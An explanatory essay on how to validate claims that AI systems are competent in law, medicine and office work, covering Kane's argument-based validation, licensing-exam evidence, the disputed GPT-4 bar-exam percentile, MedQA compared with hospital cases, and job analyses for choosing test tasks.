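# Establishing whether AI systems are competent in law, medicine and general agentic work

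## What a claim of professional competence says and what validating it requires

To claim that an AI system is professionally competent is to claim that it can do work for which people normally train and often need a license. The usual comparisons are with law and medicine, but developers make similar claims about office work in general. The evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, and others test agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code. Validating the claim means collecting evidence on whether the score supports it. Psychologists and educational testers developed most of the method for tests that people take, and AI researchers have borrowed it.

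A developer could cite the same test score as evidence for three claims about a system: that it answers bar exam questions, that it drafts residential leases well, and that it is competent as a lawyer. The first claim covers only questions of the same kind, and anyone can check it by setting the system some, as OpenAI did before reporting in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. The second covers a single kind of document, but it includes drafting for landlords with untidy facts and under the law of a particular place. Competence as a lawyer includes interviewing, advising, negotiating, keeping confidences, noticing that the client has asked the wrong question, and knowing when to turn work away, and nobody has drawn up a complete list of the tasks involved. Claims about competence in medicine and office work vary in scope in the same way.

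| Field | Test items | One kind of work | The whole occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Answers bar exam questions | Drafts residential leases well | Is competent as a lawyer |
| Medicine | Answers licensing exam questions | Writes good hospital discharge summaries | Is competent as a doctor |
| General agents | Completes benchmark tasks on mock websites | Handles a firm's expense claims well | Is competent as an office worker |

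Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, divide what a competence claim can be about into criteria and constructs. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on bar exam questions. A construct is a quality, such as legal competence, that nobody can observe directly and that people have to infer from performance. Drafting leases well is a construct until someone defines "well" in measurable terms, for example that two landlord-and-tenant lawyers would each find the draft lawful, complete and faithful to the instructions. Philosophers dispute whether constructs are real properties or only convenient summaries, but much validation can go ahead without an answer.

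Two older ideas from testing come up often. Content validity is how well a test's tasks represent the work the claim is about. A lease benchmark made up entirely of furnished city apartments would have little content validity for leases in general. Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with or predicts an outside measure, such as results with real patients or clients. To establish it for leases, testers would have to compare systems' scores with how their leases fared in use. Where no outside measure is available, testers rely on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about a quality that can't be observed directly. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, illustrate a lack of construct validity with LinkedIn puzzle games, whose players are told they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Sudoku times are a poor guide to who is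 smarter, even if the site records them to the second.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The 2014 edition of the American professional standards for testing defines validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular reading of a score for a particular use. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took a similar view in 1955, in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They called it naive to ask whether a test is valid, and their objection applies to asking this about the bar exam or an agent benchmark.

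*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) uses the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test to show that a test can suit one purpose and not another. The PSA test is reliable, and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors had nonetheless stopped recommending it widely for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, positive results lead to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve outcomes. The same test is useful for tracking the disease after a man has been treated for prostate cancer. Similarly, correct answers to a set of bar questions may be excellent evidence that an AI system will answer further bar questions correctly, but they are weak evidence of how well it handles leases and almost no evidence of whether it would give a client unwelcome advice.

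Denny Borsboom and colleagues disputed this account in 2004, arguing that validity belongs to the test itself, which is valid if differences in the attribute cause the differences in score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two positions as complementary, since Borsboom's concerns what a sound measurement is and the interpretation-based one concerns how anyone could know they had one. A buyer deciding whether a score supports a sales claim needs the interpretation-based account.

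### Kane's four inferences, applied to leases

The best-developed way to judge an interpretation comes from the psychometrician Michael Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). Kane observed that the literature gave much more guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence than on which kind a specific case called for. He proposed writing the interpretation out as an argument and using its details to decide what evidence to collect. In the mature version, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), an evaluator begins with an interpretation-use argument, which states the intended conclusion, the intended use, and the assumptions that connect the score to both. Cook and Hatala compare this step to stating a hypothesis before running the experiment. After collecting evidence, the evaluator writes the validity argument, which judges how well the assumptions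 held up and may narrow the conclusion.

Four inferences lead from a test performance to a decision. Scoring turns the performance into a score. Generalization treats that score as a sign of performance across all tasks of the tested kind. Extrapolation goes from performance under test conditions to performance in real life. The decision inference goes from real-life performance to an action, such as granting a license or buying a product.

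Suppose a developer gives its system 200 written requests for a residential lease, and the lawyers who grade the drafts accept 170 of them. The developer wants to conclude that a property-management firm can send the system's leases to tenants after a quick look.

Scoring holds if the leases that graders accept are good. To support this, the developer would have to show who wrote the rubric (the list of criteria that graders check a draft against), how it chose and trained the graders, and how often two graders working separately agree. Graders who apply the rubric correctly can still accept a bad lease if the criteria are inadequate. For example, if the rubric requires only that the lease contain a security-deposit clause, without checking the clause's terms, a draft that demands twice the legal maximum can pass.

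From 170 acceptances in 200, the developer next infers that the system would succeed on about 85% of requests like these. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for such a generalization. The test items must be independent of the system, which rules out items it was trained on, for example; they must be drawn independently from one population; and there must be enough of them. For leases, the developer therefore needs an estimate of uncertainty and a sampling plan that defines which requests count and how they were drawn. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 2.5 percentage points and gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%. If the 200 requests are really 20 originals with ten light rewordings each, and the system handles all ten versions of an original alike, the developer has only about 20 independent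 observations. By the same rough formula, the margin then grows from 5 points either side to nearly 16. The generalization fails further if all 20 originals concern one type of building in one state and the developer makes a claim about residential leases in general.

Extrapolation is the inference from the 85% test score to performance in real work, such as drafting leases for a property manager. A benchmark request might state the rent, the term and the jurisdiction, while a real landlord may forward a half-finished email and not think to mention that the building is under rent control. A good drafter would ask, but a system that has been given only complete requests could score 85% in the test and still produce an unlawful lease whenever a fact is missing. For this step, Cook and Hatala list evidence that includes the authenticity of the test setting, correlation with measures from real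 practice, and comparisons of experts with novices, who should score differently if the test draws on professional skill. The most useful evidence about leases would probably be a blind review of drafts that the system produced for actual clients, with records of later disputes where they exist.

Even a perfect forecast of performance in practice would not be enough for the firm to decide what to do. If 85% of real leases were sound, whether to send them out after a quick look would depend on what was wrong with the other 15%, who was harmed by the defects, how well the firm's present drafters do, and whether a quick look catches anything. The firm needs to run a trial with its review procedure in place, count the defects that get through, and judge how many it can tolerate, which no dataset can determine. The decision inference fails if reviewers stop reading the drafts after seeing fifty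 clean ones. It can also fail on fairness, which Freiesleben and Zezulka include among their conditions for this step. An average of 85% could hide a much lower rate of sound leases for tenants in subsidized housing.

Strong evidence for one of these inferences does not make up for weak evidence for another. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* therefore advises evaluators to concentrate on the most questionable assumptions in the chain. Machine-learning researchers are most familiar with the generalization step, but it is seldom the most doubtful one in claims about professional work.

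Evaluators who follow the method honestly often end up with a narrower claim than they might have wanted. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) applied the four inferences to a checklist for setting up and docking a surgical robot. Agreement between independent raters who scored blind supported generalization. Extrapolation had partial support, since candidates worked on a functioning robot and their results agreed modestly with an established measure of technical skill. The decision inference was the least developed, and the study concluded that the evidence supports using the checklist for feedback but not yet for accreditation. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme that rates the maturity of AI agents, sets out the same four inferences but reports evidence only for parts of scoring and generalization.

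A further difficulty in AI evaluation is that different parties usually produce the evidence for different links. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses an invented case to show how two sound studies can fail to support a conclusion that they seem to support together. One study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text. The other finds that reviewing lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a research tool's drafts. These results do not establish that the tool's finished memos are reliable, because the tool might fail to retrieve a controlling case on 20% of requests. The first study did not test retrieval and the second counted only fabrications, so a fifth of the memos could be defective without contradicting either result.

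To catch such gaps, Reynolds wants evaluators to record five things about each study: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The object tested may be a model alone in one study and a model used with a database and a lawyer in the next. Even a match on all five does not guarantee that a finding will carry over. Reviewers might catch 90% of defects on average across several systems but far fewer from the top-scoring one, if its errors are omissions that the citations don't reveal. A firm can avoid this problem by sampling its own requests and counting the defects in the final reviewed memos. The results can support a policy for that workflow, but they don't establish whether the underlying model is good at law in general.

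### Wider claims need stronger evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues propose that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Their opening example is a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

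The distance between what was measured and what is claimed also determines the kind of evidence needed. If the claim is about the thing measured, the evaluator has to show that the items cover the subject and that the result holds in any other settings the claim includes. For the bar exam claim, fresh questions across all the examined subjects would provide much of this evidence. If the claim is about something else that can be measured, the evaluator also has to show that the measured result predicts it. For example, a claim about drafting leases based on bar scores requires evidence that systems with higher bar scores draft better leases. A claim about a construct such as legal competence requires the most evidence. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct, reflect any component skills it has, and not simply track something different, such as memorization.

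Salaudeen and colleagues examine which claims can be supported by results on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and outscore non-experts on them, which is decent support for a claim about answering specialized science questions in that format. The support is weaker for a claim about scientific question-answering in general, because nobody had tested whether GPQA accuracy predicts results on other assessments. It is weaker still for a claim about general reasoning, because GPQA may partly measure knowledge or recall. An argument from GPQA to medical diagnosis would need separate evidence for each step, from GPQA to scientific reasoning, then to medical reasoning, and then to diagnosis. Developers have encouraged similarly broad inferences about agents. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024,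 it presented GPQA as a sign of graduate-level reasoning, SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects) as a sign of agentic coding, and τ-bench (simulated customer-service conversations) as a sign of agentic tool use.

A test too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one, so discarding it would waste evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019 by the original procedure, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking carried over. The published results were therefore good evidence of which model was better, but not of a model's error rate, even on near-identical data. Similarly, a mediocre lease benchmark might help a firm choose which of two systems to try out, without showing whether either is good enough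 to use.

The evidence required also depends on the stakes. Salaudeen and colleagues would require independent replication before anyone relied on a claim about reasoning for medical triage, but would accept much less evidence for a claim about puzzle games.

### What benchmark papers supply

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how far the published literature meets standards of this sort. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers, the automatic screening had found eight of the nine that belonged, so the review probably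 missed some. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded the quality it was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the paper's conclusions.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% relied at least partly on constructed ones, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most papers lacked even the simple margin of error worked out above for leases. The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4%, but their bar was not high, since they also counted papers whose authors suggested that their design better captured what users intend.

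Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate. The mean kappa over 30 questions was .524, where zero is the agreement expected from choosing randomly among the available answers and one is perfect agreement. Kappa was only .146 for how closely the tasks resemble real use and .305 for whether authors had assessed their benchmark's validity. Those two questions produced the figures of under 10% and 53.4%, respectively, so both figures are best treated as rough magnitudes. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, anything published after 2024, and benchmarks in specialist venues, where much legal and medical testing probably appears.

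On extrapolation, only 23 papers in the review compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. The review's codebook gives the example of comparing results on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, with results from supporting doctors in practice. The review's headline figure is higher, at 31.2% of papers, mostly because it includes 119 papers whose benchmark the reviewers deemed realistic in itself. That number is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than one in ten papers used complete real-world tasks.

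## What licensing exams show about people and about AI systems

Developers who claim that an AI system is competent in medicine mostly cite its answers to licensing exam questions. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years tested models on public benchmarks built from such exams. Licensing exams have an advantage over most benchmarks because regulators have used them on people for decades, and researchers have compared the scores with how doctors and lawyers later perform. Whether that record also supports claims about AI systems depends on why the scores predict performance in people.

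### What a pass certifies

Both of the main American exams set a minimum standard for entry to a profession. The Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use, takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six half-hour essays, and 80 from two 90-minute practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of materials (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*). A candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, and a total of 270 was enough to pass in the vast majority of these states when GPT-4 took the test. The examiners intend a pass to mean that someone has the minimum knowledge and skills for the usual work of a new lawyer. They test general principles rather than the law of any particular state. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gives this as one reason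 to doubt that the exam is a good proxy for competence in people or in AI systems.

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three tests: Step 1, Step 2 and Step 3. According to USMLE's *New Study* (2023), the exam is meant to ensure that licensed physicians have the knowledge and skills to care for patients safely and effectively.

Regulators rely on more than either exam. A typical bar candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, including law school, and a new doctor has completed medical school and goes on to supervised hospital work. British medical students must pass a separate assessment of clinical and professional skills, as Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

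### Medical scores and patient outcomes

The evidence that exam scores predict later performance is stronger for doctors than for lawyers. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) studied doctors who had trained abroad and then taken Step 2 to work in the United States. About a decade after the exam, patients of the lower-scoring doctors died at a higher rate.

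Norcini and colleagues returned to the question with a broader group of doctors in *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2024). They examined 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019 for heart failure, heart attack, stroke, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The 1,765 attending physicians were family doctors and general internists. After adjustment for patient, hospital and physician characteristics, the odds of death in hospital were 5.51% lower for each additional standard deviation in the doctor's combined USMLE score (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 10%). About one doctor in six scores more than a standard deviation above the average. Patients of higher-scoring doctors also had shorter stays, but the researchers thought the difference unlikely to matter in practice.

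Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 such patients die under doctors with average scores. The result implies that about 47 would die under doctors who scored one standard deviation higher. A difference of three deaths per 1,000 matters, particularly across a whole health system, but it would be hard to detect in one doctor's record.

The Pennsylvania research calls for some caution because, as the Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) points out in a long critique, its authors came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. Researchers also can't assign scores to doctors at random, so better-scoring doctors may differ in ways that the adjustments missed, for example in the colleagues they work with. But studies of practicing doctors may understate the exam's effect. Candidates who never passed don't appear in the hospital data, so any harm they would have done is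 missing from the comparison.

Evidence from other medical exams is similar. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) examined the board certification exam that internists take soon after residency, which is separate from the license. Their data covered half a million hospital stays and nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) summarizes the result as a "straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes, though ABIM sets the exam. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks in two postgraduate exams to later professional sanctions. Some other studies only compare one exam with another, which reveals little about patients.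 For example, *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, cites several studies in which students who did well in medical school exams also did well in licensing exams.

### Bar scores, ratings and discipline

Law has no outcome measure equivalent to in-hospital mortality, because good lawyers often lose and clients often never find out that their lawyer was bad. Researchers have instead used other tests, ratings by colleagues, and disciplinary records.

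In *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, Klein (1983) reported giving 485 bar applicants a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks. He concluded that this test and the bar exam measured similar but not identical skills. This gives some support for using the bar exam as a measure of practical legal skills, although Klein compared it with another test rather than with performance on the job.

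A more recent project in Nevada used a measure closer to legal practice. Researchers took the first-attempt bar scores of 524 recently admitted lawyers and asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate the lawyers on 26 skills, each on a five-point scale. On average, lawyers with bar scores one standard deviation higher were rated 0.2 points higher by judges, 0.1 points higher by supervisors, and no higher by peers. Bar scores explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings. The researchers concluded that the bar exam does not meaningfully predict how effective a lawyer will be.

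That conclusion may be a little harsh. Explaining 12% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which is modest but not negligible. The sample also leaves out everyone who never passed, and the lawyers nominated their own raters, which probably bunched the ratings toward the top and made any relationship harder to see. Only 37% of the lawyers invited took part, and it is unclear which way that biased the result. At most, the Nevada data rule out a strong relationship among people already admitted.

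The exam looks somewhat better when judged by disciplinary records. In a 2017 study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers, Kinsler found that those who had passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to be disciplined as those who had passed on their first. A literature review on the blog Excess of Democracy also reports that lawyers with lower bar scores are disciplined more often. But only about one American lawyer in 400 was disciplined in 2019, so even a doubled rate leaves nearly all lawyers with clean records. Many complaints are also about conduct that the exam does not test, such as failing to keep clients informed.

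Practicing lawyers do not necessarily remember what the bar exam tests. In 2021 Foster gave a simulated multiple-choice section to 16 attorneys, all with the "super lawyer" distinction. None would have passed, and those who had practiced longest answered the fewest questions correctly. The group was tiny and had nothing at stake, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a bar score is better evidence that someone entering the profession can learn a large body of law and reason with it than that they have the knowledge lawyers use every day.

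### Abilities that examiners take for granted

These correlations are small or moderate, but we can still infer a lot about someone from a pass, largely because examiners already know a lot about the candidates. A medical graduate who can name the right drug for an irregular heartbeat can almost certainly also remember what a nurse told her an hour ago and notice that a chart belongs to another patient. Examiners have no reason to test abilities that almost every candidate has.

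An AI system has no such background. It could choose the right drug on every exam question and then, on a ward, prescribe from the wrong patient's chart. The human studies show that people with more of the tested abilities do somewhat better, but nearly all the people studied also have the untested ones. The studies include no one with a top score who lacks the untested abilities, because such people hardly exist. In Kane's terms, the studies support the extrapolation inference for human candidates, but a developer who relies on it for an AI system needs new evidence. Alaa and colleagues similarly argue that examiners refined these tests over decades by observing people, and that there is no compelling reason to assume the tests work the same way for language models. Sun and colleagues warn more generally against assuming that qualities defined for people, such as personality traits, will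 map fully onto AI systems.

A score may also reflect different things in a person and in a model. A bar candidate studies for months and then works from memory, so a good score is evidence of diligence and of an ability to learn from limited material. Martínez observes that GPT-4 in effect took the test open-book, because its training had stored so much text in its parameters. A model's high score could still reflect sound legal reasoning, and altering the questions is one way to find out how much the score depends on familiar wording.

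Two candidates with the same total score can also make very different mistakes, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the total. Sun and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing exams, but language models sometimes chose prohibited options, which a doctor should strictly avoid.

A developer might reply that the untested abilities are mostly easy, and that any system able to pass the bar exam will have them. This is more plausible for the strongest systems of late 2026 than it was for GPT-4. Researchers can test the claim by checking whether systems with higher exam scores do better at real work, as researchers have already done for doctors.

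### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam and put its score around the top 10% of test-takers. The result is outdated as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still a well-documented example of how much a comparison with people depends on which people are chosen.

Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Uniform Bar Exam, using official multiple-choice questions from past exams and the essays and practical tasks from July 2022. They had OpenAI check that none of the questions appeared in the training data. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a human average of 68% and 49.2% for the earlier ChatGPT model. It did best in contracts, at 88.1%, and scored below the human average in torts and constitutional law. Its written answers averaged 4.2 points out of 6. Katz and colleagues put its total score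 at about 297, well above the passing score in every state that uses the exam.

The percentile is much less reliable than the score. The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and Martínez found that OpenAI's report did not explain how it arrived at one. The draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned the figure only in a footnote, citing a chart from a recent exam. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. The median score in the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 was compared with an unusually weak group.

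Martínez recalculated GPT-4's position against three other groups, using a reported score of 298.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from an Illinois chart. Martínez had to estimate the distribution of first-time takers' scores. He assumed a normal curve, doubled their published average on the multiple-choice section (143.8 out of 200) to get an average for the whole exam, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate.

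GPT-4's percentile among those who passed can be calculated from the same curve. Martínez estimates that 62% of first-timers scored below GPT-4 and 31% scored below the passing mark of 270, so GPT-4 outscored (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. The abstract of his paper gives 48%, but that is the value in his results for a score of 300, so 45% is the better figure to quote. The low percentile for written work among passers is calculated the same way, and it depends on treating everyone who scored below 135 on that half as having failed the exam. Martínez acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because some of those candidates would have made up the points elsewhere.

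He also doubted the essay score. Katz and colleagues, some of whom are lawyers, graded the essays by comparing them with answers that the Maryland bar examiners had published as good examples. They did not report using the official grading guidelines or having bar graders' training. They did not grade blind at first, but they later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded theirs. Martínez calculates that an essay score 9 points lower would put GPT-4's written work below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers. But GPT-4 cleared the usual passing mark by 28 points, so it would have failed only if the graders had been badly wrong.

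Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and found a similar score for GPT-4, with 75.6% of answers correct. In his tests, GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and the best settings. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles, so GPT-4's percentile depends partly on how well the prompt is written.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the lower estimate. They told Reuters, for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that the 90th percentile was conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they believed had set law students back. They also said they would correct some misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. Their reply, as Reuters reported it, does not address the main problem, that the February group contained so many people who had already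 failed. The abstract of the final version reports the score of 297 as a pass but gives no percentile.

The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is better supported than the claim about its percentile, and closer to what the exam is for. State regulators care whether a candidate clears the minimum, and lawyers gain little by scoring above it. A percentile suggests that the exam ranks lawyers by ability, which it does not do even for people. For readers who still want a ranking, the written half is probably more relevant because it looks more like legal work, and GPT-4 did much worse on that half.

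Models have improved a great deal since then. By 2025 the leading ones answered more than 90% of MedQA's USMLE questions correctly. The strongest current systems can pass both exams comfortably, so the exams are now of little use for telling the best systems apart.

### MedQA against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues made one of the few direct attempts to test whether exam results predict an AI system's performance on real cases. They took questions from MedQA, which typically describe a patient briefly and offer several answers. For each question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis such as pneumonia, and searched the records of a large academic medical center for ten notes in which a doctor had written it under "Assessment and Plan". The models then had to reach the clinical decision in these cases without a list of options.

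Most of the seven models in the published results, all now old, did much worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71% to 28%, while that of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, fell only from 54% to 48%. The models were not much more accurate on cases matched to exam questions they had answered correctly than on all the cases. Alaa and colleagues concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success on similar real cases.

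This comparison makes the exam look less predictive than it was. Accuracy on all the cases already includes the ones that follow a correct answer, and for a model that gets 75% of MedQA right, those are three-quarters of the total. A better comparison is with the cases matched to questions that the model got wrong. Alaa and colleagues do not list that figure in their results, but it can be derived. Let *m* be the model's accuracy on MedQA, *r* its accuracy on all the matched cases, *α* its accuracy on cases matched to questions it got right, and *β* its accuracy on cases matched to questions it got wrong. If every question carries the same weight in all of these figures, then

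*r* = *mα* + (1 − *m*)*β*, and so *β* = (*r* − *mα*)/(1 − *m*).

For Orpomed, one of the specialized medical models, this gives (0.24 − 0.49 × 0.38)/0.51, or about 11%. The last column of the table gives the result for each model.

| Model | MedQA questions | All matched cases | Cases after a correct answer | Cases after a wrong answer (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
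| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Orpomed was more than three times as likely to get a real case right when it had answered the matching question correctly as when it had answered it incorrectly. The ratio was about five for PMY MedLlama, and between two and three for JSL MedLlama and Biomerge. Llama 3's gap was smaller, at 17 percentage points. A correct answer made little difference only for GPT-4 and Chimera Llama. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, which could shift the derived ones by up to about five points, enough to erase GPT-4's gap but not the four largest gaps. The equal-weighting assumption is a bigger source of uncertainty. For example, the derived column will be off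 if the MedQA accuracy covers questions that had no matched cases.

For most of these models, MedQA was a reasonable guide to which topics they would handle better in real notes. This may be partly because some conditions are easier in any format, but a hospital could still use the results to decide where to trust a model.

MedQA was a poor guide to which model to choose. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam questions and first on the hospital cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.06, effectively zero, but with so few models the true correlation could be anything from clearly negative to clearly positive. The exam ranking is also slightly unclear, because Alaa and colleagues write that GPT-4 came first on MedQA, but their results table puts PMY MedLlama first, by 75% to 71%.

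GPT-4's results are particularly hard to interpret because it often gave no answer to the hospital cases. If the researchers counted those as errors, its 28% accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones, which a hospital would want to treat differently. Missing answers would also make the exam look less predictive than it is. If GPT-4 had failed to respond to a random half of the cases, its accuracy on the rest would be 58% after a correct exam answer and 51% after a wrong one, a gap of about 7 points instead of 3.5. Without GPT-4, the correlation across the other six models rises to about 0.18, which is still weak.

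Factors other than lost medical skill contribute to the drop in accuracy from exam to hospital. A model can sometimes guess the right option in a multiple-choice question, and Alaa and colleagues found that every model's accuracy on MedQA fell as they added options. Hospital notes are also longer and full of details irrelevant to the decision, whereas exam writers include only what a candidate needs. The matching is also rough, since two patients can receive the same drug for different reasons, and a model that suggests a sensible alternative to the doctor's choice would presumably lose the point.

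Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and suggest that hospitals could run such comparisons on their own records and publish only the results, which would avoid sharing patient data. Repeating the experiment with a few dozen current models would give a much better estimate of whether exam scores help a hospital choose between them. It would still measure agreement with what doctors wrote down, so trials would be needed to find out whether patients do better.

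## Choosing tasks that represent the work

Exam questions don't test abilities that nearly every human candidate has, so a test of an AI system's professional competence needs a wider range of tasks. Before choosing them, evaluators have to decide which job the claim of competence is about. A "competent lawyer" could be a public defender, an in-house lawyer at a bank, or a sole practitioner who mostly writes wills. Tasks drawn from one of these jobs would represent the others badly.

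### Starting from a job analysis

The standard way to define an occupation's work is a job analysis. Researchers ask people who know the job what tasks it involves, how often they come up and how much they matter. The broadest is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with nearly 18,800 task statements for 923 occupations. It classes tasks as core or supplementary and records how often people do them, from yearly or less to hourly, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026). Workers also rate tasks' importance on a five-point scale, but some ratings are missing. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) excluded 26 occupations from its analysis because none of their tasks had an importance rating.

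O\*NET is too coarse to serve as a test plan. It lists 22 tasks for lawyers, one of which covers wills, deeds, mortgages, leases, contracts and patent applications. A system that had only drafted leases could be credited with that whole task.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the Uniform Bar Exam, drew up a much finer list of 179 tasks in 2019. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* describes a survey of 14,846 lawyers about what newly licensed lawyers do. About a fifth were newly licensed, and the rest had supervised or worked with newly licensed lawyers. NCBE randomly assigned each respondent one of four versions of the survey, so nobody had to rate all 179 tasks. The table gives the newly licensed lawyers' ratings for eight tasks. The frequency scale is 1 (yearly), 2 (quarterly), 3 (monthly) and 4 (weekly), and the criticality scale runs from 1 (low)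 to 3 (high).

| Task | New lawyers who do it | Frequency | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify issues in a client's matter | 92% | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Schedule meetings and other work | 86% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Interview clients or witnesses | 80% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Negotiate the resolution of a dispute | 68% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Check for conflicts of interest | 60% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| End an attorney-client relationship | 46% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
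| Maintain a client trust account | 22% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Represent a client after conviction | 12% | 2.0 | 2.2 |

NCBE recommends giving more weight to tasks that more people perform, that come up more often and that are more critical. Evaluators of AI systems can do the same, but they shouldn't simply multiply the ratings for these three factors, because a weekly task scores only twice as much as a quarterly one on the frequency scale, although it comes up 13 times as often.

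The criticality ratings are an even worse stand-in for harm. New lawyers rated scheduling as slightly more critical than representing a client after conviction, and experienced lawyers did so by a wider margin, 2.2 to 1.8. They were presumably thinking of a new lawyer's ordinary practice rather than a client who stays in prison. Evaluators therefore need a separate estimate of the harm done when someone does the task badly. A simple weight is the number of times a year the task comes up, multiplied by the average cost of a failure. A weekly task whose failures cost $200 would get a weight of 10,400, and a yearly task whose failures cost $20,000 would get 20,000. The yearly task would then have about two-thirds of their combined weight.

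Examiners also commonly leave out any task that fewer than half of new practitioners perform. This rule would exclude work on trust accounts, which hold clients' money. That is reasonable for an exam that every new lawyer takes, but it would be a serious omission in testing a system that a small firm wants to use for its accounts. The results also vary by kind of practice. In NCBE's data, 149 of the 179 tasks meet the cutoff among sole practitioners, and 104 meet it among lawyers in legal services and public interest work. Job analyses also go out of date. NCSBN, which runs the American nursing license exam, repeats its own every three years, according to its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025).

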